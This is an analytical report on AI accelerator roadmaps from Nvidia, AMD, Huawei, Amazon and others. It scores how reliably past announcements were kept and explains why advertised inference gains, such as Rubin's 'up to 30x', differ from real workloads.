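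The same estimate puts the rack's price at $41.6 million, or $289,000 per package. Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million for a Rubin rack, or $108,000 per package. At these prices, a package would cost 2.7 times as much for twice the speed, so performance per dollar would fall by a quarter. This is weak evidence, because the two banks may well have counted different equipment and memory prices are changing fast. Still, readers can't infer what computing will cost from a doubling of speed on Nvidia's roadmap.

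### Feynman

Feynman is Nvidia's next new architecture. In March, NVIDIA (2026) said the platform around it would include a new CPU called Rosa, an inference chip called LP40, new networking parts, and Kyber racks with both copper and optical links. According to the roadmap slide, the GPU would use die stacking and custom HBM. 大原 (2026) noted that Nvidia had made nothing else public about the GPU itself. Any speed quoted for Feynman is therefore an extrapolation.

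Only the size of the scale-up domain can be used to calculate a growth rate from Rubin to Feynman. For Feynman, Nvidia plans to use eighth-generation NVLink and co-packaged optics to join up to 1,152 packages across several Kyber racks, 16 times as many as a Rubin rack holds. Nvidia has been vague about when it will take the smaller step to 576 packages. The slide showed it in 2026, according to 大原, while Huang seemed to link it to Rubin Ultra in his speech and Tom's Hardware listed it under 2028.

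Most claims about how Feynman will be made come from the press. Jon Peddie Research (2026) wrote that Huang had confirmed TSMC's A16 process, but the roadmap passage in Nvidia's transcript doesn't mention it. In November, 聯合新聞網's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* relayed Taiwanese industry reports that Feynman would use A16 with power delivered from the back of the chip, stacked dies and HBM5 memory. A16 is a reasonable guess, since TSMC designed it for such chips and the timing fits. The article's power figure is less convincing, because it has Feynman starting at 1,000 watts, which Rubin already exceeds by a wide margin.

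It is unclear which memory the chip will use. Hardwareluxx expects a custom version of HBM4, Tom's Hardware expects custom HBM4E, and Jon Peddie Research allows for HBM4E or HBM5. SK Hynix's November 2025 roadmap placed custom HBM4E between 2026 and 2028 and HBM5 between 2029 and 2031, which favours HBM4E for a chip that ships in 2028.

Nvidia's 2028 date for Feynman could mean the start of mass production or the first shipments to customers. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor* reported in August that mass production should start in the second half of 2028, but neither Nvidia nor TSMC had confirmed this. TSMC began producing Rubin in quantity in early 2026, and complete racks shipped in August. If Feynman takes as long to go from production to shipment, it would reach customers in volume in the first half of 2029.

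Software may slow the first Feynman systems too. Nvidia has published Feynman's software identifier, which Ibarra, Shan and Nishball interpret as a sign of an entirely new architecture family (*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, 2026). Rubin can run the low-level programs that engineers wrote for Blackwell, but Ibarra and colleagues expect that engineers will have to rewrite many of them for Feynman, as they did when moving from Hopper to Blackwell.

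大原 suggests that the stacking may serve a plan Nvidia researchers published in 2021 to build GPUs from modules and combine them differently for AI and for science. They estimated that limited memory bandwidth accounted for 28 to 30% of running time in deep learning, whereas unlimited bandwidth would speed up scientific programs by only about 5%. Nvidia has at least started to separate the two markets. In November 2026 it announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific simulation that it plans to ship in 2028. Deutscher (2026) reports in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* that it will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with just over 28,000 in Rubin.

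Huang resigned the same month, and 聯合新聞網 reported worries in Taiwan that Nvidia might revise Feynman's specification without him. In Nvidia's results, published on 17 November, Kress said "our roadmap is on track". She gave no new figures for either chip.

### AMD

AMD's MI400 series was its generation for 2026. The main product, the MI455X, has 432 GB of memory, 50% more than Rubin. AMD promised an FP4 peak of 40,000 trillion operations per second, 14% more than Rubin's dense peak. AMD sells the MI455X in the 72-chip Helios rack.

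At the CES trade show in January 2026, AMD said that the MI500 series would follow in 2027, made on a 2-nanometre process and fitted with HBM4E. It promised up to 1,000 times the AI performance of the MI300X of 2023. AMD was presumably comparing larger systems or including software gains, because the figure can't refer to a chip's peak speed. The MI455X's FP4 peak is only about 15 times the MI300X's dense FP8 peak, so the MI500 would have to be more than 60 times as fast as the MI455X. The 1,000-fold figure is therefore of no use for forecasting the hardware.

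### Chips for half of the job

Several of these roadmaps now include chips designed for only one of the two stages of answering a request to a model. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer token by token, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth.

Huawei has announced two versions of the Ascend 960, the 960PR for prefill and the 960DT for decode and training. The 960PR has twice the FP4 speed of the 960DT but a quarter of its memory bandwidth, so it can do about 3,300 FP4 operations per byte read from memory, compared with about 420 for the 960DT.

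For decode, Nvidia is developing chips with the team from Groq, an inference-chip designer whose technology it licensed. The LP35, due alongside Rubin Ultra, adds support for Nvidia's four-bit format, and the LP40, due in 2028, adds NVLink. For prefill, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX in 2025 but left it out of its 2026 roadmap. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) relays a claim by the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo that Nvidia has revived it for the first quarter of 2027, with 288 GB of HBM4 instead of the 128 GB of cheaper graphics memory originally planned. Changing the memory would probably require a new chip design.

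This makes future generations harder to describe with a single number. A data centre that mixes Rubin Ultra with LP35 chips may run models much faster than its total peak performance suggests, and measuring its capacity in H100-equivalents will not show the difference.

### Huawei

Huawei has published more than anyone else about the late 2020s. It presented its plan in a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) recorded the figures for the Ascend 950 in 2026, the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. Huawei's April 2026 slides still scheduled the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 (Huawei, 2026).

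In September 2026 Huawei moved the 960DT forward by three quarters and the 960PR by one quarter, and added the Ascend 980 for 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026). City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) also reported the earlier date and Huawei's commitment to a new generation each year.

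At the same time, Huawei raised the 960PR's specified FP4 speed from 4,000 to 8,000 trillion operations per second and the 970's from 8,000 to 14,000. It lowered the 970's FP8 speed from 4,000 to 3,600. Huawei's rotating chairman said the chips' computing specifications would keep doubling, but FP8 speed now rises only 1.8-fold from the 960 to the 970.

From the 950DT in 2026 to the 980 in 2029, the plan implies these rates:

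| | 950DT | 980 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak (trillion/s) | 1,000 | 7,200 | ×1.9 |
| FP4 peak (trillion/s) | 2,000 | 28,000 | ×2.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 38.4 | ×2.1 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 144 | 384 | ×1.4 |

Huawei's planned improvements are fast but start from a low level. At eight-bit precision, the Ascend 960, due in 2027, will be about as fast as one Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. The 980 would reach 3.6 H100-equivalents in 2029, compared with 8.8 for Nvidia's Rubin, which will be three years old by then. The 980's memory bandwidth, 38.4 TB/s, would be twice Rubin's, so it might compete better at generating text than at training. Huawei calls the 980's figures preliminary, and outsiders won't be able to check them for years.

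Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its planned Atlas 960E system links 4,096 chips to perform 8 quintillion FP8 operations per second, according to DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026). Six or seven of Nvidia's Rubin racks, with 72 chips each, would match that speed. The Atlas chips are connected by near-packaged optics, which place the optical converters beside the chip package instead of inside it. Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*, reports that Huawei designed the system for models with up to 10 trillion parameters.

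In 2025, Huawei announced the Atlas 960, a system of up to 15,488 chips, for the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Converge Digest. That maximum is the number of chips the network can support, and customers may install fewer. The Atlas 950 is designed to support up to 8,192 chips, but the one Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024.

Huawei may have a commercial reason for its openness. Chinese developers have to rewrite their software to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and they are more likely to do so if they know what Huawei plans for the next several generations.

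### Companies that build chips for themselves

Amazon, Google and Microsoft design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. They tend to disclose less about future generations than Nvidia does, and later, because they can share specifications privately with their own engineers.

Amazon has given the most detail about its plans for 2027. In December 2025 it promised that Trainium4 would have at least six times the FP4 speed of Trainium3 and four times the memory bandwidth. A year later it raised these targets to ten times and five times, with twice the memory capacity and twice the energy efficiency, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026). It expects the first servers to begin operating in the second half of 2027. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, attributed part of the improvement to AI agents that ran hundreds of design experiments and made a key circuit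 30% more energy-efficient (MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* (2026)).

Multiples like these are hard to convert into a specification. Head Topics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* assumes they apply to each chip and gets 25,000 trillion dense FP4 operations per second, 288 GB of memory and 24.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That would be 71% of Rubin's dense FP4 speed and about 1.3 times its memory bandwidth, a year or so after Rubin. But ten times the speed at twice the efficiency would require five times the power, which seems too much for one chip, so the speed and efficiency figures may not have the same basis.

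Better support for shorter number formats also inflates the advertised gains. When Amazon first promised a sixfold gain over Trainium3 at FP4, it promised only a threefold gain at FP8. Trainium3 runs no faster at FP4 than at FP8, so a factor of two in the sixfold gain came from adding proper FP4 support.

Amazon is still buying heavily from Nvidia. Amazon's cloud chief said in December that the company would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

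Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 in January 2026, with 216 GB of memory and an FP4 peak of more than 10,000 trillion operations per second. The chip was already running in one of Microsoft's data centres by then, so an outside forecaster would have had no official specification until after the hardware existed.

Google's public commitments for 2027 and beyond, described earlier, cover the quantity of TPUs and Broadcom's part in making them, but not the chips' specifications. Google may have to publish more as its business with outside customers grows. Observer (2026) reports that sales of TPU systems contributed to the 103% growth in Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

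OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. They did not give the chips' speed, memory capacity or manufacturing process. A rollout of over three years will probably include more than one generation of chip, so the 10 gigawatts can't be converted into a firm amount of computing.

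### The suppliers' timetables

All of these plans except Huawei's depend heavily on TSMC and the three HBM makers. The suppliers' roadmaps run about as far as the chipmakers' own:

| Year | TSMC processes | TSMC packaging | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A16 | more capacity for stacking dies | HBM4E for Rubin Ultra and MI500 |
| 2028 | A14 | packages of 14 reticles | custom HBM for Feynman |
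| 2029 | A12 and A13 | 40-reticle systems; stacks of two A14 dies | HBM5, on SK Hynix's plan |

If Feynman uses A16, there is little slack between the start of A16 volume production in 2027 and a launch in 2028. Stacking its dies would also depend on SoIC, TSMC's process for bonding one die directly on top of another. DonanımHaber reports that TSMC aims to process 50,000 wafers a month this way by the end of 2027, and Feynman would have to share that capacity with every other stacked chip.

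HBM4E is a smaller risk for the products of 2027, since SK Hynix has already shown a stack of it.

A rough guess from suppliers' plans is that a 2030 chip would be made on the A14 or A12 process, with HBM5 memory beside it in a package much larger than today's. A designer would have to settle most of these choices by about 2028. The chip's number of dies, speed and cost are still unknown.

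## How often have announced roadmaps been kept?

The record below scores 14 announcements on date, specification and configuration. The date counts as kept if customers received the product in quantity within the window the maker first gave, even if that window was a whole year. Slips are counted from the end of the window. The specification counts as kept if every figure reached at least nine-tenths of the first value the maker published for it, and as partly kept if only some did. The configuration is the size and form of the system around the chip. Lead time runs from the first dated statement to the end of the window. Quantities are left out because makers rarely publish numbers that outsiders can check.

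A list like this tends to make chipmakers look more reliable than they are, because people forget cancelled products. A cancelled accelerator has no launch, reviews or benchmark results, its maker stops talking about it, and databases of chips that people can use, like Epoch AI's, leave it out. Here a cancellation counts as a missed date. But nobody can count the plans that makers dropped before announcing them, and these 14 are well-known cases, not a random sample.

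| Product | First dated promise | Promised for | Lead time (months) | Slip | Specification | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Maxwell | March 2013 | 2014 | 21 | none | missed | none given |
| Nvidia Pascal | March 2014 | 2016 | 33 | none | partly kept | none given |
| Nvidia Volta | March 2015 | 2018 | 45 | none (early) | kept, just | none given |
| Nvidia Hopper | April 2021 | 2022 | 21 | none | kept | partly kept |
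| Nvidia Blackwell | April 2021 | 2024 | 45 | none | kept | racks late |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | June 2024 | 2025 | 19 | none | kept | kept |
| Nvidia Rubin | June 2024 | 2026 | 31 | none | partly kept | kept |
| AMD MI300 | June 2022 | 2023 | 19 | none | no firm figures | kept |
| AMD MI325X | June 2024 | Q4 2024 | 7 | none | partly kept | kept |
| AMD MI350 | June 2024 | 2025 | 19 | none (early) | kept | kept |
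| Intel Falcon Shores | February 2022 | 2024 | 34 | cancelled | missed | missed |
| Intel Rialto Bridge | May 2022 | mid-2023 (samples) | 13 | cancelled | missed | missed |
| Tesla Dojo | August 2021 | 2022 | 16 | 7 months or more | unclear | unclear |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | September 2025 | Q4 2026 | 15 | none, according to Huawei | kept, according to Huawei | open |

Makers kept the date in 11 of the 14 cases. Ten of the shipped products have specifications that can be compared with the original promise, and six met it. Three more announcements, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra and Rubin CPX and AMD's MI455X, are too recent to score.

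### Nvidia's 2013 roadmap

In March 2013 Nvidia announced two future architectures. Maxwell would come in 2014 with unified virtual memory, which lets the graphics chip and the main processor share one set of memory addresses. Volta would follow at some later date, with memory stacked inside the graphics chip's package and a memory bandwidth of 1 TB/s.

A year later, Nvidia inserted a new architecture, Pascal, between Maxwell and Volta. According to Smith (2014), in *NVIDIA Updates GPU Roadmap; Unveils Pascal Architecture For 2016*, Nvidia moved unified memory from Maxwell to Pascal and stacked memory from Volta to Pascal. "No products have been removed," Smith wrote, but Maxwell shipped in 2014, as scheduled, without its main planned feature, and Nvidia left Volta with no release date or published features.

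Maxwell's perfect score for the date is also a little too high, because the chip that shipped in early 2014 was for gaming cards. The M40, a Maxwell card for training neural networks, didn't come out until late 2015.

Nvidia kept the revised plan much better. The P100, the first Pascal chip, shipped in mid-2016 with stacked memory and NVLink. Nvidia had said in 2014 that each link would carry 20 GB/s, and Hardwareluxx lists 40 GB/s per link for the finished chip, or 20 in each direction. The P100 had 16 GB of memory, half the 32 GB Nvidia had mentioned in 2015. *Nvidia reveals details about its next-gen Pascal GPU* (Tyson, 2015) gave 2018 as the date for Volta, but the V100 arrived in autumn 2017. Its memory ran at 900 GB/s, a tenth below the figure from 2013.

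### Hopper and Blackwell

In April 2021, Nvidia put Hopper on a roadmap for 2022 and Blackwell for 2024, calling them only "Ampere Next" and "Ampere Next Next". It met both dates, but did less well on the narrower promises it made closer to launch.

In March 2022 Nvidia said the H100 would be available from the third quarter of that year. VectorShift, in a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, says Hopper was in its 13th quarter of sales, so the first sales fell between August and October 2022. If Nvidia meant calendar quarters, it was about a month late at most. The H100's memory bandwidth rose from the announced 3 TB/s to 3.35 TB/s. The systems built around the chip took longer to arrive. Nvidia had promised its own eight-chip server for the same quarter but was only beginning to ship it worldwide in spring 2023. It also announced a scale-up domain of 256 H100s, which never became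 a volume product.

Blackwell had a more serious problem. In May 2024 Huang told investors that production shipments would start in the quarter to July and grow in the quarter to October, and that customers would have data centres running by the following quarter. On 3 August, *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report by The Information that a design flaw would delay the chips. The report relied on two unnamed people who helped to produce the chip and its servers.

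Nvidia confirmed part of this at the end of the month, saying it had changed one of the masks (the stencils that define a chip's layers) to improve the yield (the share of chips that work). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4* (2024) explained that this meant redoing some layers of the B200. The chip's capabilities did not change. Nvidia expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in its fourth quarter, which runs from November to January. Fortune (2024) noted that shipments would still begin in the second half of the year, as promised, but late in that period.

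Huang later said that the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault". According to Quartz's *Nvidia's CEO says a design flaw in its new AI chip was*, he attributed such trouble to Nvidia having to bring all seven of the new chip designs the Blackwell system needed into production at the same time.

After the fix, Blackwell sales grew quickly, to about $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025. Blackwell was one to two quarters late by Huang's statement in May, but not late by the 2021 roadmap.

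The new NVL72 rack took longer than the chip. It was Nvidia's first liquid-cooled system of that size, and during the winter of 2024–25 journalists reported overheating, leaks and faulty connections between chips. Nvidia's partners reached large volumes only in spring 2025. That May, Nvidia said the largest cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 racks a week on average. A customer who had planned for complete racks in late 2024 therefore waited up to half a year longer.

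### Rubin

Rubin is the best recent test because Nvidia announced it early and in detail. Nvidia first named it in June 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, and in March 2025 narrowed the date to the second half of 2026, according to KitGuru. The first complete racks shipped in August 2026, and Nvidia announced in its results for the quarter ended 25 October that the NVL72 "has shipped". By November, Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Rubin's revenue in its first quarter shows that it was shipping in volume.

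The specification was less stable:

| | First figure (2025) | Current figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, highest advertised peak per rack (quadrillion/s) | 3,600 | 3,600 | none |
| FP8 peak per rack (quadrillion/s) | 1,200 | 1,260 | +5% |
| Memory per package (GB) | 288 | 288 | none |
| Memory bandwidth per package (TB/s) | 13 | 19.2 | +48% |
| NVLink bandwidth per package (TB/s) | 3.6 | 3.0 | −17% |
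| Scale-out bandwidth per rack (TB/s) | 28.8 | 32.4 | +13% |

Nvidia raised Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth after the first announcement, then reversed part of the increase. The last increase, to about 22 TB/s, came in January 2026, when AMD was listing 19.6 TB/s for its MI455X, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026).

The 19.2 TB/s figure is far above the one Nvidia announced in March 2025 but 13% below the 22 TB/s promised to anyone ordering racks in spring 2026, so whether it counts as a success depends on which promise it is compared with. TechRadar reports that archived copies of the product page show Nvidia cut the figure between 1 and 11 September 2026, just as the shipments promised for that autumn were due to begin. It also says the change went unreported for at least six weeks. Some of Nvidia's other pages still gave 22 TB/s.

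In September 2025 the market research firm TrendForce had warned that Nvidia might abandon the faster memory, or reserve it for some products, if suppliers couldn't make enough. By March 2026 SemiAnalysis expected early shipments to run at closer to 20 TB/s. Nvidia then did both of the things TrendForce had described. It lowered the bandwidth figure for the rack and cut the figure for the eight-chip server by even more. It also reduced that server's memory from 2.3 to 2 TB.

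In March 2025, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reported the claim that Rubin would be 3.3 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra. The claim has held up at eight bits, where Rubin's rack is 3.5 times as fast. At four bits, it holds only if Rubin's sparse peak is compared with the older rack's dense one. NVIDIA now gives a dense FP4 figure of 2,520 quadrillion operations per second, 2.3 times Blackwell Ultra's 1,080. In September 2025, a year before the final figure of 35 quadrillion per package, SemiAnalysis had already listed a dense figure of 33.3 quadrillion.

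### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

Nvidia had promised Rubin Ultra, with its four-die packages and Kyber rack, for the second half of 2027. In March 2026 Huang showed Kyber on stage. Nvidia also announced NVL576, which would be the first system to use co-packaged optics inside a scale-up domain, according to SemiAnalysis (2026).

According to Hardwareluxx, the first signs of trouble with the chip's packaging appeared within two weeks, at the end of March. In June SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version. It gave no reason, but the suspected cause is the bending that makes very large packages hard to build. Nvidia hadn't commented when Hardwareluxx published its article.

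SemiAnalysis followed with a longer list of changes on 6 July:

- Kyber had moved back by more than twelve months, to 2028, because the circuit board at its centre (the midplane) was too hard to manufacture.
- The larger NVL576 would probably also be late, or would ship only in small numbers.
- Nvidia had dropped its substitute for Kyber, which joined two racks of the current design back to back. Cloud companies had objected to what SemiAnalysis called its "odd design and heavy operational burden".
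- The optical switches for joining many racks had moved to Feynman.

The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* adds that Nvidia planned to make up the shortfall by selling more Rubin racks of the existing design. Shares in Asian suppliers fell, Ibiden's by as much as 10% and Kingboard Laminates' by 18%. The declines show that investors believed the report or feared that others would, but they are weak evidence that it was true, especially as analysts attributed most of the declines to profit-taking after very large gains.

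Nvidia denied the delay and said its product roadmap remained unchanged, according to DIGITIMES's *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. Nine days after the report, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but didn't address the rumours about Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Taiwanese suppliers told Tu that the problem was unlikely to alter Nvidia's chip roadmap. The chip roadmap could hold even if the rack is late, since Nvidia could put Rubin Ultra chips in its existing racks. In November Kress repeated that the roadmap was on track, again in general terms.

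The latest evidence on Rubin Ultra's schedule is Rubin HPC, a scientific chip that Nvidia announced in November for 2028. It has too many cores to fit on two dies of today's size, so Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) infers a four-die layout like the one planned for Rubin Ultra. Nvidia therefore seems to expect that it can build such packages by 2028, which is equally consistent with a four-die Rubin Ultra arriving in 2027 as promised and with a postponement to 2028.

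The reports about Kyber seem more likely to be right than wrong. They name a specific part and a specific fault, while Nvidia has referred only to "the roadmap", which could mean only the list of names and years. A false statement to investors would be risky for Nvidia, but a statement this general could be true even if the reports are right. Whether customers receive Kyber racks in quantity by the end of 2027 will settle the question.

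If only the two-die chip ships, Rubin Ultra's peak performance will be about the same as Rubin's. NVLink 7 isn't expected to be faster per package than the links originally planned for Rubin, so nearly all of the improvement would come from the newer memory.

### Other makers

Intel has the worst record here. In February 2022 it announced Falcon Shores for 2024, a package that would combine conventional processor cores with GPU cores. In May it added Rialto Bridge, a successor to its existing data-centre GPU, with samples due in mid-2023. In March 2023 it cancelled Rialto Bridge and moved Falcon Shores to 2025. It then removed the conventional cores from Falcon Shores, although combining the two types had been the point of the design. In January 2025 it said it would use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip and concentrate on the next design, Jaguar Shores.

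AMD kept all three of its dates. It promised the MI300 for 2023 and launched the main version, the MI300X, that December. The MI325X went into production in the fourth quarter of 2024, as planned, but with 256 GB of memory instead of the announced 288. AMD originally planned the MI350 series for the second half of 2025 but released it in June, with its full 288 GB.

AMD's MI400 series was due in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*, SemiAnalysis reported that production and adoption of the series' main chip, the MI455X, would be delayed, and AMD replied that its Helios rack was "on target for 2H 2026". AMD launched Helios in July. The launch doesn't show whether SemiAnalysis was right, because its report concerned volume. That will remain unclear until AMD's sales figures show how many racks customers received.

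Tesla presented Dojo, a training computer built from chips of its own design, in August 2021, and Elon Musk said it would be running the following year. In 2022 Tesla postponed the first full-sized system to early 2023, and it announced the start of production in July 2023. In August 2025 Musk disbanded the team and called the planned second version an evolutionary dead end, though he said in January 2026 that work on a third version would resume. Only Tesla used Dojo, so outsiders never learned how much of the promised system the company built.

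Microsoft can't be scored because it gave no public date for Maia 200. The Information reported in June 2025 that the chip had slipped by at least six months, from 2025 into 2026, and Microsoft introduced it in January 2026. Delays like this probably happen at every company that designs chips for itself, and outsiders learn of them only through leaks.

Huawei promised the Ascend 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026 and listed it as shipping in September. The evidence comes from Huawei itself, and most buyers are in China, where few outside laboratories can test the chips. The large system built around the 950 is harder to judge, because the version Huawei showed in July 2026 had only an eighth of the maximum number of chips.

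### Which promises slip

Lead time doesn't predict slips in this record. Nvidia kept the two promises it made furthest ahead, almost four years in advance, while Intel dropped a chip that was due to sample within 13 months. This is partly because early promises cover a whole year and rarely include a specification, which makes them easy to keep. Nvidia's misses came when it committed to a particular quarter, as it did with Blackwell in May 2024, or to a figure that depended on suppliers.

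The maker matters more. Nvidia and AMD together kept all ten of their dates, while Intel and Tesla kept none of their three. Nvidia and AMD had customers waiting for each product and could fund the next one from sales of the last. Intel was trying to enter a market where it had few customers, and Tesla could always buy Nvidia's chips instead, so both had less to lose by cancelling. By this reasoning, a new entrant's roadmap deserves much less trust than an established seller's, and a company's record could change quickly if its sales fell. But ten dates kept during a boom are weak evidence of how Nvidia or AMD would behave in a slump.

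Chips have also been more punctual than the systems around them, at least when the system was new:

| Nvidia system | Rack or network design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 256-chip domain for the H100 | new | never a volume product |
| Blackwell NVL72 | new | large volumes up to half a year late |
| Blackwell Ultra NVL72 | reused | on time |
| Rubin NVL72 | reused, third version | on time |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber | new | reportedly delayed to 2028 |

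Nvidia can test a chip by itself, but a rack also depends on suppliers of boards, cables, pumps and power equipment, and one faulty part can delay the whole rack. Nvidia describes Rubin's rack as the third generation of one design, and this continuity probably helped cloud companies bring it into service in half the time Blackwell took. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but forecasters should allow more time for a new rack design than for a new chip in an existing one.

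Announced plans have been less reliable for larger systems. When Nvidia launched Blackwell in 2024, it said the chip's links could join up to 576 GPUs, but customers got domains of 72. Buyers of the earlier H100 had got domains of 8 GPUs instead of 256. No maker in this record has delivered a system near its network's maximum size, in volume, on the date it first gave.

Repeating a promise adds little to its credibility. Nvidia reaffirmed Rubin Ultra in March 2026, about three months before the reported cancellation of the four-die version, and Huang gave his timetable for Blackwell about ten weeks before news of the flaw broke. Leaks have been more informative. The reports of trouble with Blackwell, Rubin's memory and Maia 200 were all essentially right, while the two reports about Kyber and the MI455X are unresolved. People may remember accurate leaks better than false ones, so this record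 too could overstate how reliable leaks are.

### How a yearly schedule can survive delays

When a feature is late, Nvidia usually moves it to a later product rather than delay the current one. Maxwell arrived on schedule in 2014 because Nvidia moved unified memory to Pascal. If the reports about Rubin Ultra are right, it will arrive in 2027 because Nvidia has moved the four-die package and the optical switches to later products.

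Releasing a somewhat weaker chip on time is often sensible. Customers prepare buildings, power and cooling for a particular year, so they may prefer it to a better chip that arrives twelve months late. It also protects the maker from losing a year of sales because of a single faulty part. But it means that a record of on-time releases can overstate how reliably the planned technology was delivered.

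A placeholder name gives a company even more freedom over what it releases. In October 2023 Nvidia showed investors a roadmap of yearly product releases, with a product called X100 following the B100 in 2025. Many readers assumed the X100 would be a new architecture, though The Next Platform had noted that the X might be a variable. The 2025 product was Blackwell Ultra, a refresh of Blackwell. Nvidia released a new product every year as promised, but new architectures still arrived about two years apart.

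The same system name can also come to refer to different hardware, as happened when Nvidia switched from counting packages to counting dies and back. Huang justified the first switch by saying that "Blackwell was named wrong", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. The original NVL576, a single rack, is now called the Kyber NVL144, while the NVL576 in SemiAnalysis's July report links eight racks with optical cables, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. With four dies per package, the newer NVL576 would contain 2,304 dies, four times as many as the original.

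To score a roadmap fairly, one has to record each product's number of dies, memory, links and domain size when its maker announces it. If only the name and year were checked, Rubin Ultra would count as a success if Nvidia shipped any version of it in 2027. That would include the two-die version, which would not increase peak performance per package, although Nvidia promised to double it.

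## How much of an advertised gain appears in real workloads?

Published figures for Rubin's gain over Blackwell in running language models range from about 2 to 30 times. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives the highest figure, which is for coding agents. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, reported a tenfold gain on the model DeepSeek R1. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Rubin data with newer Blackwell results and found a 5.4-fold gain per megawatt and a fivefold gain per dollar.

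Two more figures come from MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that the industry consortium MLCommons organises and companies run themselves under shared rules. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput in the Inference v6.1 round of September 2026. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than 10 times the throughput per watt in a new test of AI agents.

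| Gain | Baseline | Model | Number format | Unit | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 30× | GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | apparently NVFP4 | per megawatt | Nvidia, awaiting SemiAnalysis's review |
| over 10× | GB300 | Kimi K3, agents | not given | per watt | Nvidia, provisional MLPerf result |
| up to 10× | GB200, 2025 software | DeepSeek R1 | NVFP4 | per megawatt | CoreWeave |
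| 5.4× | GB300, July 2026 software | DeepSeek R1 | NVFP4 on Rubin | per megawatt | CoreWeave (Rubin), SemiAnalysis (GB300) |
| 5× | GB300, July 2026 software | DeepSeek R1 | NVFP4 on Rubin | per dollar of total cost | CoreWeave (Rubin), SemiAnalysis (GB300) |
| up to 3.7× | GB300 | not given | not given | system throughput | Nvidia, under MLPerf rules |

Ibarra and colleagues give the GB200 as the baseline for the figures of 5.4 and 5 in their opening summary, but the GB300 in their detailed comparison. They had not verified CoreWeave's data, which came from a pre-production rack with no scale-out network.

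### Throughput against speed per user

All of these figures can be correct, because an operator can trade total throughput for speed per user. Serving more users together raises the total, but each user waits longer for every token. In an example from *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany SemiAnalysis' continuously updated inference benchmark, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cuts throughput from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per chip.

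The same trade-off applies to Rubin. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites an MLPerf result of 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 requests running at once, or 32 per user. With five requests, the same class of system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. A tenth of requests waited more than nine seconds for their first token when 1,536 were running, compared with 0.2 seconds when five were.

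A simple model shows why the gap between two chips depends on the speed at which they are compared. Suppose a chip needs a + c × b seconds to produce one token for each of b users. Here a is the fixed time for reading the weights and passing messages, and c is the extra time per user. Each user then gets s = 1 ÷ (a + c × b) tokens per second, and the total is:

throughput = b × s = (1 − a × s) ÷ c

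Throughput falls to zero at a speed of 1/a, the fastest the chip can serve anyone. A new chip that does everything twice as fast halves both a and c, which gives these gains:

| Speed per user, as a share of the old chip's limit | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|
| near 0% | ×2 |
| 50% | ×3 |
| 80% | ×6 |
| 90% | ×11 |
| 97% | ×34 |

The new chip is exactly twice as fast in every row, but its maker could truthfully advertise "up to 34 times" because the old chip's throughput falls almost to zero near its limit.

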